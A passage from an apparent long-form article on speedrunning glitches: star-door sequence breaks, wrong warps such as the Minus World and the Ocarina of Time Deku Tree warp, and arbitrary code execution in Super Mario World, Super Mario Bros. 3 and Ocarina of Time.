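The star count is only a rough measure, though, because it tracks the guards that players can avoid, and avoiding a guard does not always save time. In the remake for the Nintendo DS, the fastest route once rose from one star to three. ALAKTORN and MKDasher explain in *Super Mario 64 DS in 8:58.41* that the two extra stars gave them access to a room with another rabbit. When Mario talks to a rabbit near a wall, the game pushes him out of the rabbit and through the wall. From there he could get behind a locked door and skip a Bowser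 level. MKDasher had the idea in 2012 and moved Mario through the wall by editing his position, which showed that the rest of the route would work. They did not get the actual clip to work until 2014, when ALAKTORN tried jumping behind the rabbit instead of running.

Runners still race the superseded star counts as separate categories. Time Extension's *Mario 64 Speedrunning Declared "Dead" After Isane Feat* (2024) reports that the runner Suigi held the records for 120, 70, 16, 1 and 0 stars at once in November 2024. The 16-star race may be the most popular in speedrunning, even though nobody has needed 16 stars to finish the game since 2007.

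### Rules that fail in combination

In most of these tricks, each part of the program does what its code specifies, but it relies on a condition that another part normally maintains. The jump routine in *Super Mario Bros.* relies on Mario being outside the wall. The code for putting down the rabbit relies on an earlier check. The long jump relies on drag to limit backward speed, and the floor test relies on Mario staying less than 32,768 units from the center of the map. A programmer could test any of these parts separately and find nothing wrong.

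Star doors have a similar weakness. The game checks the star count when Mario tries to open one, but not again in the rooms beyond. The designers assumed that if he was past the door, he had the stars, so a player who gets him there another way doesn't need to collect them.

Some sequence breaks are simpler. Mario is supposed to need all 120 stars to reach the castle roof, but Forward and colleagues describe a precise jump from a boundary wall that gets him there without them. The jump exploits a mistake in the level's layout that a careful look at the map could have caught. The missing speed limit is also visible in a single line of code, but its consequences can't be seen from that line alone.

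Combinations are harder to check because there are so many of them. A game with only 100 rules that could affect one another would have 4,950 pairs, which a patient team could examine one by one, but about 75 million combinations of five. Nearly all of those would do nothing interesting, and a real game has far more rules. The moat door depends on at least five things: unlimited backward speed, the 16-bit floor test, the missing water, the speed that Mario keeps between levels, and the button press that restores it. Players found this combination because they had wanted to open that door for years and knew what was stopping them.

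A trick can still work after one of the things it depends on is removed. In the original American version of *Metroid Prime*, Samus can get the Space Jump Boots as soon as she lands on the planet. The player stands on Samus's ship, locks her view onto a distant plant, dashes sideways and releases the lock, which sends her flying to a high ledge. The Japanese, European and reissued American versions need a different target, so players climb to a nearby room, lock onto a creature hanging from the ceiling, and back out over a cliff to the ship without breaking the lock. The rest of the jump is the same.

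## Wrong warps: loading the wrong place

In a wrong warp, the player takes an ordinary door or pipe and comes out somewhere the game's developers never connected to it. The moat door in *Super Mario 64*, by contrast, was hard to open but led to the basement as the developers intended.

In many games, when the player enters a door or pipe, the game reads one or more variables from RAM, uses them to find an entry in a lookup table, and loads the place listed there. Another part of the program is supposed to have set those variables correctly beforehand. If the player enters too early, or changes a variable at the last moment, the game looks up a different entry. It may even read past the end of the table and use whatever byte is there.

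*Super Mario Bros.* has simple wrong warps. TASVideos explains that a single variable determines where every pipe and vine on the screen leads, and that the game updates it as the screen scrolls. In level 8-4, one pipe sends Mario back to the beginning and a later one leads to an underwater area. If he walks a little past the first pipe, the game loads the later pipe's destination, so he can turn back, enter the first pipe and come out underwater.

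The opposite trick works in level 4-2, where a hidden vine leads to a warp zone, a room with pipes that skip whole worlds. If Mario gets far enough toward the right edge of the screen, he can enter the next pipe while the variable still holds the vine's destination, even if the player hasn't made the vine appear.

### The Minus World

Level 1-2 also has a warp zone, with pipes to Worlds 4, 3 and 2. Players normally reach it by running along the top of the ceiling, past the exit, and dropping down at the far right. If Mario instead clips through the wall beside the exit and takes the first pipe, he arrives in an underwater level called "World -1", or the Minus World.

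doppelganger (2024), in *the minus world explained v2.0*, traces this to a variable at address $06D6 and a small table of destinations:

| Warp zone | Left pipe | Middle pipe | Right pipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1-2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| End of 4-2 | 36 | 5 | 36 |
| Reached by the vine in 4-2 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

The zone at the end of 4-2 has only one pipe, but the table needs three numbers. The game also uses these numbers to choose the small pictures, or tiles, it draws above the pipes. Tiles 0 to 9 are the digits, the next 26 are the letters, and tile 36 is blank. The developers used 36 for the two missing pipes so that nothing would appear above them.

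The game sets the variable in two steps. As Mario nears the end of 1-2, an invisible object changes it from 0 to 1, which marks the pipes ahead as warp pipes. When the screen has scrolled all the way to the right, another invisible object replaces the 1 with the number of the warp zone and displays "Welcome to Warp Zone!" That number is 4 for the zone in 1-2 and 5 or 6 for the zones in 4-2. A player who comes over the ceiling always triggers the second step before reaching a pipe, but one who clips through the wall can reach the first pipe while the variable is still 1.

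When Mario enters a pipe, the game uses only the last two bits of the variable to pick a row of the table, so 4, 5 and 6 become 0, 1 and 2. The leftover 1 has the same last two bits as 5, so the game picks the row for the end of 4-2. The middle pipe now leads to World 5, and the other two lead to World 36, which doesn't exist. The game looks for it anyway:

1. It numbers the worlds from 0, so it looks up position 35 in a list of where each world's levels begin. That list has only eight entries. The byte at position 35 is 51, which is really the code for level 7-1.
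2. It then looks up position 51 in the list of level codes, which has 36 entries. This is past the end again, in a table of addresses. The byte there is 1, the lower half of the address where the game stores the enemies for level 1-1.
3. It reads that 1 as a level code. Code 1 is the underwater layout shared by levels 2-2 and 7-2, so the game loads that.

The game draws a blank tile for the world number at the top of the screen, so the dash after it looks like a minus sign.

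Nobody can finish this level on the cartridge. The level's data sets a destination for the exit pipe only if the player is in a matching world, and it stores that world's number in three bits, enough for Worlds 1 to 8. World 36 never matches, so the destination variable still holds the current level, and the pipe keeps returning Mario to the start until time runs out.

The Famicom Disk System version loads a different place. According to Super Mario Wiki's *Minus World*, Mario swims through the layout of level 5-3, among floating copies of the princess and a headless Bowser. Legends of Localization's *Super Mario Bros. Translation Comparison* attributes the difference to the hardware, and the address byte in step 2 suggests how the hardware could cause it. Disk games run from memory that begins at $6000, as NESdev documents, while the cartridge's program begins at $8000. If the lower half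 of the address of 1-1's enemy data is different on the disk, the same faulty lookup returns a different level code. A shift of exactly $2000 would leave the lower half unchanged, so this explanation works only if the makers also arranged the data a little differently on the disk.

Players can finish the disk version's Minus World, which continues through levels -2 and -3. Level -3 is a castle, and the game ends there because it treats any castle completed in World 8 or later as the last one, though players still see the message that the princess is in another castle. TASVideos (2009) published a TAS that finishes the game this way and linked to a recording of it playing back on a real console. Players have since used the Minus World as a step toward code execution.

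Nintendo has tried several ways to keep players out. In the arcade version, it removed some of the ceiling bricks used for the clip, but players found other ways through the wall. In the remakes for later consoles, the same pipe leads to World 4, so it no longer matters how Mario reaches it. In *Too Difficult Even for a Developer*, Nintendo's developers recall that for the Super Nintendo remake they kept harmless glitches and fixed those that might interfere with a player's progress. *Nintendo World Championships: NES Edition*, a recent collection of short challenges, runs the original game but detects the wall clip and rewinds the player to before it.

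### The door in the Deku Tree

*The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time* (1998) has a much larger table. ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Wrong Warp Explained* counts 1,556 records, each of which specifies an area to load and a position for Link. Every entrance has at least four records in a row, because Link can arrive as a child or an adult, by day or by night. If an area has cutscenes that play on arrival, their records come next. The game stores only the number of an entrance's first record, E, and works out the rest:

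- Normal arrival: E, plus 2 if Link is an adult, plus 1 if it is night
- Arrival with cutscene number c: E + 4 + c

When Link beats the boss of certain dungeons, a column of blue light carries him to a cutscene elsewhere. This blue warp sets both E and c. Runners use a glitch that makes Link try to play his sword or a stick as if it were an ocarina, which lets them keep control of him during the warp. They then open the door back into the dungeon on exactly the right frame. The door replaces E with its own entrance number but leaves c unchanged.

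In the Deku Tree, the first dungeon, the door's number is 594 and the blue warp has set c to 1, so the game loads record 594 + 4 + 1 = 599. The Deku Tree's records end at 597, and 599 belongs to the next area in the table, the collapsing tower just before the final battle. Link arrives there as a child, having skipped nearly the whole game. He needs the Master Sword to win, but a cutscene in the battle shows it being knocked out of his hand even if he never had it, and he can then pick it up from the ground.

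ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Wrong Warp* lists other ways to change E. For example, if Link dies at the right moment in the Deku Tree's boss room, he reappears at the entrance to the second dungeon.

These warps often crash the game because it tries to play a cutscene after each one. The tower has no cutscene for this case, so the game uses a pointer left over from the last cutscene the player saw, which other data may have replaced in memory. Some switches and other temporary settings also carry over, and the game applies them to the new area. For example, if Link knocks down a certain ladder in the Deku Tree, a gate in the tower is already open when he gets there.

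Runners used the warp before they fully understood it. In *Submission #3592*, SwordlessLink (2012) describes making a TAS with it in about a week and says that the last cutscene played determines where Link goes. According to the later ZeldaSpeedRuns explanation, the destination comes from the table, and the leftover cutscene affects only what happens on arrival. The later account is more convincing because it predicts the exact record. SwordlessLink had Link die instead of saving and restarting, which would have played the title screen's cutscene. Both explanations call for that precaution, so the mistake didn't affect the TAS.

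The discovery began on February 19, 2012, according to Ray, in *The Heartbreaking History of Speedrunning in ‘Ocarina of Time’*. A player posted a video showing how to skip the cutscenes at the end of dungeons, and others noticed that in the Fire Temple the trick sent Link to the Forest Temple. Within days, someone had used it to reach the credits. SwordlessLink credits r0bd0g and sockfolder with the warp from the Deku Tree, which followed that spring. Ray gives these record times:

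| When | Record | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2012 | 54:02 | No wrong warp |
| Between February and April 2012 | 46:52 | Fire Temple to the credits |
| April 2012 | 34:59 | Deku Tree to the collapsing tower |
| Mid-2014 | 18:10 | Same warp |
| September 2018 | 17:04 | Same warp |

Wrong warps cut about 19 minutes in roughly two months. Runners took over six years to cut the next 18 minutes, through better play and other glitches, such as a quicker way to get the bottle that the setup requires.

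Runners then found faster routes that manipulate the game's memory more directly. Kotaku Australia reports that the first cut the record from 16:58 to 12:59 by going straight to the credits. Nintendo Life's *Speedrunner Beats Zelda Ocarina of Time in Under 10 Minutes* (2020) describes a 9:56 run that used code execution.

The older route remained in use in a category that bans those methods, where more than 1,100 people have recorded runs, but it too was not the fastest. Scott (2024), in *Pure Luck (and Glitch Hunting) Shaves Minutes off the Most Competitive Ocarina*, reports that in 2017 the runner Dannyb posted a video of an experiment in another dungeon, Dodongo's Cavern. Dannyb had repeatedly loaded copies of the same room until the walls and floors stopped working. The game crashed at one particular spot, and for years nobody could explain why.

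In January 2024 the community worked out that loading too many solid objects makes their data overflow its reserved space and overwrite the floor's data. With the right objects, part of the floor becomes an exit to the collapsing tower. By late February, runners had used this exit to lower the category's record from 12:57 to 10:52. The game's best-known wrong warp had stood for almost twelve years before anyone found a better one, although players had known how to duplicate rooms since 2009.

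In an early TASVideos thread on these warps, one member guessed that players already knew 80% to 90% of the warps made with a spell that returns Link to a chosen spot. The guess may well have been right, but it covered only one known method, and the 2024 warp came from a different one.

### A stray write in *Prince of Persia*

In the *Super Mario Bros.* and Deku Tree wrong warps, the game writes sensible values to its variables but uses them in the wrong combination. The *Prince of Persia* glitch in Challenger's 2026 run instead corrupts the level number, during the extra frame the game runs after the player quits.

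On that frame, pieces of loose rubble use leftover pointers and appear as a cloud of garbage somewhere on the screen. If the prince is touching the cloud, the game writes a value to a place it shouldn't. This can change his health, his appearance, the cheat settings or the current level number. The run skips 15 of the game's 20 levels by changing the level number.

The rest of the game's data doesn't always match the new level. The clock stays on the screen because the game still acts as if the prince were in level 1, and the player has to save, quit and continue to remove it. In level 17, Challenger has the prince die while touching the exit because the game would otherwise get stuck at the start of level 20.

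The same menu option causes a different glitch in the version for the PC Engine, another console. Choosing "Game End" lets the prince walk through closed exit doors as the screen fades, so players can skip 60% of the game.

### Places nobody designed

A sequence break changes the order in which a player reaches the designers' levels, but a wrong warp can also lead to places that nobody designed. *Super Mario Bros.* has 32 intended levels. It stores the world and level numbers in one byte each, which allows 65,536 combinations, but each combination leads to a one-byte level code, so the game can start reading a level from at most 256 addresses. Some of those addresses give the ordinary levels again.

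Other addresses don't hold level data. The game builds a level by reading bytes in pairs until it reaches the byte FD, which marks the end. In 1-2, for example, the pair 68 7A places a pipe three blocks tall in column 6, row 8. Nothing identifies these bytes as level data, so if the pointer leads elsewhere, the game builds whatever scenery the bytes there would describe. A contributor to Retrocomputing Stack Exchange writes that most of the 256 possible worlds are unplayable and that some load their data from RAM, whose contents change during play.

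Wrong warps can lead to garbage, but some in *Ocarina of Time* play unused cutscenes that the developers left in the game, according to ZeldaSpeedRuns' *Warp Results by Scene*.

Players knew about the extra Mario worlds before they had a way to reach them. According to Legends of Localization, which warns that some details may be wrong, a Japanese strategy guide writer found the 256 worlds by editing the console's memory and announced that ordinary players couldn't get there. Players later found a way by swapping *Super Mario Bros.* for a tennis game and back while the console was running. The tennis game stores its count of the player's steps at the address where *Super Mario Bros.* keeps the world number for continuing a game, so each step moves the start forward by one world. According to Super Mario Wiki, the Minus World is still the only one of these worlds that players can reach on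 the original cartridge with the controller alone.

The glitched levels in *The Lost Levels* stayed hidden for much longer. GamesRadar+'s *Discovering new Super Mario Bros levels* reports that the runner Kosmic used a wrong warp to enter a version of castle level B-4 that had the layout of A-3. A castle ends with an axe, which moves the player to the next world. A-3 ends with a flagpole, which adds one to the level number, so Kosmic went on to B-5, a level that shouldn't exist.

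In the original version, this only leads back into the normal levels. But another player, Simplistic, realized within a day that the Super Nintendo remake handles saved games differently. In the remake, players can keep raising the level number until the game runs past the end of its list and fills the screen with junk. Kosmic got through one of these levels partly by remembering the layout of the normal level underneath. By then, the game was 39 years old and the remake more than 30.

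## Arbitrary code execution: making the game run the player's instructions

Kosmic's junk levels appear because the game reads unrelated bytes as level data. In arbitrary code execution (ACE), the processor runs unrelated bytes as instructions, so a player who can choose those bytes can make the game play its ending.

A processor that jumps to the wrong place usually just crashes the game. To get something useful out of the jump, a player has to complete four steps:

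1. Corrupt a value the game relies on, such as a pointer or a position in a table.
2. Get the game to use that value when it chooses what code to run next, so that the processor jumps to memory the player can influence.
3. Have useful bytes waiting there, put in place earlier through ordinary play.
4. Get the processor back to the game's own code without a crash.

The runner Dannyb told Digital Trends that code execution in any game requires control over some region of memory (step 2) and a way to send the processor there (step 3). Step 4 matters because a run only counts if the game then shows its ending.

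Newer consoles such as the 3DS have protections against running bytes that the game has written to memory, but the Nintendo 64 has none, according to ZeldaSpeedRuns' *SRM Primer*.

### Yoshi and the Charging Chuck

In *Super Mario World* (1990), a Super Nintendo game, Mario can ride Yoshi, a dinosaur that catches things with its tongue and swallows them. The game keeps its moving objects, called sprites, in numbered slots, and each kind of sprite has a few fixed properties. One property gives Mario a power-up when Yoshi eats the sprite. Another makes Yoshi's tongue pass through it. Masterjun explains in *Submission #4315* (2014) that the Charging Chuck, an enemy in football gear, has both. The power-up property was apparently a mistake, but it did no harm as long as Yoshi couldn't catch a Chuck.

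Players use a coin to get a Chuck into Yoshi's mouth. If Mario touches the coin just as Yoshi's tongue catches it, the coin disappears, but the game still records the tongue as holding whatever is in the coin's slot. If a Chuck then appears on screen and takes that slot, the game moves it onto the tongue. The Chuck's immunity doesn't prevent this because it only stops the tongue from catching a Chuck.

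When Yoshi swallows the Chuck, the game looks up a power-up routine for the Chuck. None exists, so the lookup returns a meaningless address, $014A13, and the processor jumps there. The result depends on what the player has prepared.

Hackaday describes how the runner SethBling used this in January 2015 to finish the game on an ordinary Super Nintendo in 5:59.6. In this version, the processor ends up in the table that stores the sprites' horizontal positions and runs those numbers as instructions. For example, the byte A9, or 169 in decimal, makes the processor load the number that follows, so an object at position 169 can serve as that instruction. Moving the object one pixel to the side would produce a different instruction.

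SethBling therefore carried shells and other objects to exact spots before feeding the Chuck to Yoshi. The finished table changes the byte that stores the game's mode, the equivalent of OperMode in *Super Mario Bros.* According to freek.dev's *Reprogramming Super Mario World* (2015), the byte changes from 14 (an ordinary level) to 1C (partway through the credits), both in base sixteen.

Another player, Jeffw356, had discovered the method on an emulator. SethBling's achievement was doing it by hand, with some help in practice. The video description, reproduced in HN Theater's *Hacker News Comments on Super Mario World*, links to an album of pixel-perfect locations, a modified copy of the game and an emulator script that displays the relevant values.

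Carlsagan42 soon improved the time to under two minutes, according to freek.dev. *Speedrunner 'Beats' Super Mario World Within A Minute* (Key, 2018) reports that SethBling cut the record from 1:13 to about 54 seconds on January 30, 2018. For that run, SethBling connected four controllers and held down certain buttons on them to supply part of the code.

### Code from the controllers

The buttons are a much better source of code than shell positions, because a TAS author can change all of them on every frame. The console stores the buttons' states as bytes starting at address $4218, with one bit for each button. For example, holding B, Select, Up and Right on the first controller gives the byte A9. The difficulty is making the processor jump to $4218 and run those bytes as code.

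*Submission #3957* (Masterjun, 2013), a TAS that takes 1:39.74, uses a different glitch to create a sprite with the number FA. No such sprite exists, so the game jumps into the table that records where to draw things on the screen. Each entry has four bytes: horizontal position, vertical position, the number of the picture to draw, and its properties. Masterjun wanted the first three to be 4C 18 42, which means "jump to $4218". A player can set the first two bytes by moving an object, but the third depends on what the object is. The P-Switch, which Mario can carry, uses picture 42, so Masterjun placed one at horizontal position 4C and vertical position 18.

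The setup was laborious because the P-Switch had to be in a low-numbered slot. Masterjun created five Yoshis to fill the higher slots and later had to sacrifice four of them. His run worked on a console, unlike an earlier run by antaasas that used the same glitch but depended on an emulator bug.

In May 2014 Masterjun replaced all this with the Chuck, which took 41.98 seconds. The address it leads to, $014A13, has no memory chip behind it. When the processor reads from such an address, it gets whatever byte last traveled along the wires between the processor and the rest of the console. Programmers call this open bus. Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun (2019), in *Submission #6432*, trace what the processor does there:

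1. The last byte was 01, so the processor reads 01 as an instruction and 01 again as its operand. This instruction fetches a byte from RAM, and Yoshi's position determines which one. If Yoshi is in the right part of the level, the byte is 17.
2. Now the processor reads 17 17. This instruction fetches a byte from the address stored at $0017 and $0018, where the game keeps a copy of the buttons on the first controller. The player can therefore choose the next byte by holding certain buttons, and chooses 06.
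3. The instruction 06 06 doubles the byte at address $0006 and discards any overflow, which turns FF into FE. FE then becomes the next instruction. The processor comes back to this step twice more, and the byte becomes FC and then F8.
4. FC sends the processor back to a lower address, from which it can approach $4218 from below. F8 only changes a setting for arithmetic and leaves the last byte alone, so the processor runs it over and over at one address after another.
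5. At $4016 the byte unexpectedly comes out as FB. This switches the processor into a mode meant for imitating an older chip, in which it can survive the few hundred garbage instructions that still lie ahead. It then reaches $4219, among the controller bytes.

Doomsday31415 and colleagues call the change from F8 to FB a miracle, since without it the run would crash.

The payload then has eight bytes per frame, and it uses five of them to wait for the next frame and jump back to read it. It has to set the game mode to 18 and the cutscene number to 8, repair the settings the detour changed, and restart the game's main loop. Masterjun's original payload did this in five frames. The 2019 version takes three because it calls a game routine that already sets the mode and the cutscene. Together with better movement, this brought the time down to 41.68 seconds. The team also found two-frame payloads,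 but they worked only on emulators.

For April Fools' Day in 2012, Masterjun submitted a TAS that crashed the game as fast as possible, and the notes explain the trick with the coin and the Chuck. The site rejected the run for having an uninteresting goal. The run lasted 41.67 seconds, almost exactly as long as the 2019 run that reaches the credits. Players in 2012 could already send the processor to the wrong place about as quickly as they can now, but they needed two more years to learn how to control what it did next.

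### Another way in, twelve years later

In August 2025, a user called oddboo posted a way to send the processor into open bus without the Chuck, in TASVideos' *User Files for Super Mario World*. When a Koopa without a shell jumps into an empty one, the game writes the Koopa's slot number into a variable belonging to the shell. Another glitch turns the shell into a Yoshi, and the game uses the same variable to look up the Yoshi's next mouth action in a table. Only the values 0 to 3 are valid, so a Koopa in slot 6 makes the game read past the end of the table, and the processor jumps to $01221D, which is in open bus.

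That run reached the credits in 2,549 frames, 44 more than the record. oddboo could not improve it further and asked for help.

On February 25, 2026, oddboo posted a way to run code without using the controllers. TASVideos measures a run by the length of its input file, so a setup that triggers by itself a few seconds after the last button press would save time. But by then nobody is pressing the buttons that would supply the code, so oddboo used the addresses just before $4218. The console's circuits set some of the bits there, and open bus supplies the rest. Two of the bytes hold the result of the last division, which the player can change by having Yoshi stick out its tongue a certain distance. Together the bytes form an instruction to jump into the game's code, which returns safely.

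oddboo's demonstration takes 2,412 frames, or 40.13 seconds, but it doesn't reach the credits. On the way, the processor writes to the flag that marks a level as underwater, and Mario starts swimming through the air. oddboo listed 20 addresses that the same trick could jump to, including the one in the demonstration, and hoped that the method would lead to a new record.

The same post explains the lucky value at $4016. When idle, the console's controller port always sets the lowest two bits at that address to 1, so the byte F8 (11111000) comes out as FB (11111011).

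### Total control

A payload that jumps to the credits can be short because the ending is already on the cartridge. To run new code, a player can use a technique called total control, in which a short payload reads more bytes from the controllers, stores them in RAM and then jumps to them.

In January 2014, a team demonstrated arbitrary code execution on a real console at Awesome Games Done Quick, a charity speedrunning event. The run begins like the P-Switch TAS, according to *Submission #4156* (Masterjun, 2014). A device plugged into the controller ports plays the whole run and can imitate eight controllers. After about 100 seconds, the glitch takes effect and the device starts to send code. Each controller supplies two bytes, and the payload reads all eight controllers three times a frame. That makes 48 bytes per frame, or nearly 2,900 a second, enough to fill the main RAM of an NES in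 less than a second. The team used these bytes to program playable versions of *Pong* and *Snake* inside *Super Mario World*.

If the glitch gives the player only a few bytes at first, the player can work up to total control in stages. In *Pokémon Plays Twitch*, Cecil, Liusvaara and Potter describe a run from the following year's event. They played the Game Boy game *Pokémon Red* on a Super Nintendo through an adapter. They reset the console while it was saving, which corrupted the save file so that the player owned 255 Pokémon, far more than the game has room for. Swapping two of the extra Pokémon in the menu swapped other parts of memory, including the list of items. Throwing away an item then lowered a single byte by one.

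They used these menu commands to write a program of about 13 bytes. It reads the buttons on two consecutive frames, subtracts one reading from the other and stores the result. They needed two readings because the adapter cancels out opposite directions, so a single reading can't produce every byte. This small program loaded a larger one that could read input faster, and that one loaded another. By the end, they had moved from the Game Boy game to running a chat program on the Super Nintendo, which displayed live messages from the event's viewers.

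A player can take total control of a game without a machine to enter the inputs. SethBling once entered 331 bytes of code into *Super Mario World* by hand, when a single mistake would have ruined the attempt. It took him almost an hour, according to Digital Trends.

Starting to use arbitrary code execution also no longer requires much expertise. IgorOliveira66X (2026) began the project described in *Submission #10588* without knowing some of the basic ideas of code execution and learned them along the way with help from ChatGPT. The project is a *Super Mario World* TAS of more than two and a half hours that rewrites the game as it runs. The first addition was a 335-byte routine, placed in unused memory right after code that the game runs on every frame. It lets the second controller change Mario's power-ups, the music or the game's mode at any time. IgorOliveira66X later replaced the game's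 main loop with a version that also runs the added code.

Counting the routes to the ending is pointless once a player has total control, because any program that sets the right bytes would be another route. It makes more sense to count the separate glitches that allow code execution. *Super Mario World* has at least three: the nonexistent sprite, the Chuck and the Koopa in the shell.

### *Super Mario Bros. 3* in 0.78 seconds

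Masterjun and ais523 (2019), in *Submission #6466*, finish *Super Mario Bros. 3* (1988) in 0.78 seconds without leaving the title screen. Their route starts with a hardware fault in the NES. The console's sound hardware fetches recorded samples from memory on its own, and if it does this just as the program reads the controller, the program can misread which buttons are pressed. The usual remedy, described in NESdev Wiki's *Controller reading*, is to read the controller several times and compare the results.

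*Super Mario Bros. 3* keeps reading the controller until two readings in a row agree. This normally takes two readings, or three or four if the fault occurs. Each extra reading takes 124 microseconds. No human can change buttons 8,000 times a second, but a machine plugged into the controller port can. If it presses different buttons for every reading, the readings never agree, and the game stays in the loop for as long as the TAS author likes.

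The delay matters because of when the game reads the controller:

1. The reading takes place during the interruption at the start of each frame. The processor can't see the whole cartridge at once, so the game first switches to the sections, or banks, that it needs for this work. It switches back when it has finished.
2. A second interruption comes late in the frame and jumps to address $A826. By then the first should have finished long ago. If the machine has kept it going, the wrong bank is still in place, and the processor lands in the middle of an unrelated routine.
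3. The two interruptions begin to interrupt each other. Eventually the processor runs a stray byte that resets the stack pointer, which determines where it stores the addresses it must return to. The next time it stores one, it overwrites the bytes that tell the game how to handle interruptions.
4. The processor arrives at the start of RAM. Most of the bytes there are zeros, which it can run without harm, and among them are the bytes that record the buttons.

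Even then, the run could not enter a jump to the ending directly. The routine that prepares the ending is at $8FE3, and the instruction to jump there is 20 E3 8F. But the game cancels out Left and Right if the player presses them together, and does the same for Up and Down, so the buttons cannot produce E3 or 8F. The run therefore uses a series of smaller instructions to write 8F into the address just after the button bytes. It gets that value by repeating a jump that lowers the stack pointer each time, then copying the pointer when it reaches 8F. It then enters 20 E1 with the buttons, which combines with the stored 8F to make a jump to $8FE1. That address is two bytes before the routine, and the processor runs on into it.

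An earlier version, shown to an audience in 2016, seemed to finish the game. It reached the scene with the princess and then froze, because the byte that stores the game's mode was wrong. Masterjun and ais523 write that correcting this byte took months of work.

Anyone who reads the disassembly will find the loop, and a programmer on the NESdev forum remarks that such a loop would hang if someone fed the controller "a very rapid turbo signal." But by itself the loop only freezes the game. To see that it is part of a route to the ending, a glitch hunter also has to know how the cartridge switches banks, when the second interruption arrives, and that the hardware accepts thousands of button presses a second.

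The usual tools could not have found it either. Emulators for TAS work normally accept one set of buttons per frame, so every reading within a frame is the same and the loop ends at once. Alyosha, an emulator programmer, had to write a version that accepts new buttons for each reading. In the formula from the beginning, s(t+1) = F(s(t), u(t)), the input u(t) was a single byte for each frame. Here a frame has room for more than 130 readings, each potentially a different byte. Trying every possible sequence with one input per frame would therefore have missed this route.

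The run works on a real NES, though not every time. One possible reason is the timing of the sound hardware relative to the processor. According to NESdev Wiki's *DMA*, one detail of this timing is random each time the console is switched on.

Members of TASVideos disagreed about whether to count the run as an improvement, since nobody appears to play the game in it. The judge decided that gameplay is whatever achieves the goal and accepted the run. The judge also pointed out that the site had rejected a *Kirby Avalanche* run that likewise went from the title screen to the ending, but used a debug code the developers had put there on purpose.

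People can also execute code in this game by hand. Hackaday's *Arbitrary Code Execution Is In Another Castle!* describes a method in which the player moves objects to write values into memory, then uses a pipe glitch to run them. It takes about three minutes. Changelog's *Reprogramming a game by playing it (an unbelievable Super Mario 3 speedrun)* reports that when the runner Zikubi first used it for a record, it cut about eight minutes from the previous time.

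The idea for the 0.78-second run came up in a chat on July 7, 2016, according to the run's notes on TASVideos. ais523 worked on the assumption that almost every game allows code execution, perhaps even the very simple ones. Masterjun guessed the same for at least the Super Nintendo games and expected many NES games to have a major glitch nobody had found.

Several later finds fit this guess, including those in *The Lost Levels* and the disk version of *Super Mario Bros.* In July 2026, TASVideos (2026) published a run of the American *Super Mario Bros. 2* that uses rapid button presses to run code in the first room and jump to the last one. But these are some of the most thoroughly searched games, so a find in one of them is weak evidence about a game that nobody has examined. The judge of the *Super Mario Bros. 3* run also expected few other games to allow the same trick from the title screen.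 The trick only works if a game uses recorded samples, rereads the controller in a way that a player can exploit, and has something useful happen when the loop runs too long.

### A pointer to something that is gone

The code execution in *Ocarina of Time* comes from a mistake that also affects modern software. The game loads characters and objects into a shared area of memory and removes them when Link leaves, so that others can use the space. When Link picks up a rock, the game stores a pointer to the rock's data. On every frame, it uses the pointer to update the rock's position and angle so that the rock moves with him.

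If the game removes the rock while Link is holding it, it should also clear the pointer. But if the rock is off camera when Link walks into the next area, the game removes the rock and keeps the pointer. It then continues writing a position and an angle to the memory where the rock used to be, even after something else has loaded there. Players call this stale reference manipulation. Security researchers call the underlying error a use-after-free. A talk at the hacker conference DEF CON, listed on InfoconDB's *Legend of Zelda*, presents the game as an example.

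ZeldaSpeedRuns ranks the possible effects by how much power they give the player. The weakest is changing ordinary data, such as the contents of a chest. The next is changing a pointer to a routine, which makes the game run a different part of its own code. The strongest is making the game run data the player wrote, which most speedrun categories ban.

The any% notes on TASVideos describe the full exploit in a TAS that finishes in 6:37.33. Link first collects certain items and walks back and forth between two areas, because the order in which objects load determines where each one is stored in memory. He then picks up a rock while the camera is far away and walks into the next area and back, appearing to carry nothing. By then, the code for a different object, which gives a reward for jumping across some platforms, has loaded where the rock was in memory.

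When Link drops the invisible rock, the game writes the rock's angle over part of an instruction in that code. The angle has to be one of 44 values out of a possible 65,536, a range of about a quarter of a degree. The altered instruction sends the processor into Link's data, where two other angles are stored next to each other. The player has already set both by turning Link in the right directions, and together they form an instruction to jump to the controller inputs.

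The game reads only the first and third controllers, and each supplies one instruction per frame. It reads the third only so that players can enter a code to delete a damaged save file. The third controller always supplies a jump back to the game's own code, which prevents a crash. Over six frames, the first controller's instructions change the game's pointer to the current cutscene so that it leads to the credits, which then start to play.

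A player called Glitches0and0stuff started the search in October 2019, after noticing that an object held by Link's boomerang turned into a door when Link changed rooms. Two weeks later, the player used the effect to change a chest's contents. The first code execution came on November 10, according to Glitch City Laboratories' *The Legend of Zelda*, and players had total control about a month after that. The runner ZFG1 used the glitch to bring in a spaceship from *Star Fox 64* that the developers had left unused on the cartridge. TechSpot reports that players had previously needed a cheat device to see it.

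Players had seen similar oddities at least as early as 2007, but at that time an object that changed into something else was just a curiosity. According to the TAS notes, the difference by 2019 was better tools, which let players look much more closely at the game's memory.

Even in November 2019, some players underestimated the glitch. The first payload had only two instructions, and a member of the TASVideos forum concluded that the glitch would probably not affect any% times. The TAS finishes in 6:37.33, which is 13 minutes and 32 seconds faster than the site's previous submission. Human runners can enter the code as the save file's name, and Digital Trends mentions a former record of 3:55.3.

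## The 2025–2026 search for code execution in Super Mario Bros.

In early 2025, players could run their own code in the original *Super Mario Bros.* only by swapping cartridges in a running console, even though the game had received plenty of attention. A half-joking list on TASVideos counts 274 submitted runs, including those of modified versions and close relatives.

The way in came from its sequel, *The Lost Levels*, and from someone who wasn't looking for a glitch.

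### A crash in the last level

On March 13, 2025, Twitter user LuigiSidekick posted clips of a casual playthrough of *The Lost Levels* on a Nintendo Switch. In one of them, Mario falls into lava in the final level, 8-4, and the game stops with an error message. GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game* reports that speedrunners didn't notice the clip for weeks. *Mario's Next ACE*, in the weekly speedrunning newsletter The Gold Split, calls it a miracle that they noticed at all, since games crash all the time and LuigiSidekick had no connection with speedrunning.

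On March 28, Simplistic6502 saw the post on a chat server for NES programmers, reproduced the crash in an emulator and traced it to a routine called DuplicateEnemyObj. The notes in *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.818* (alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues, 2025) describe the fault.

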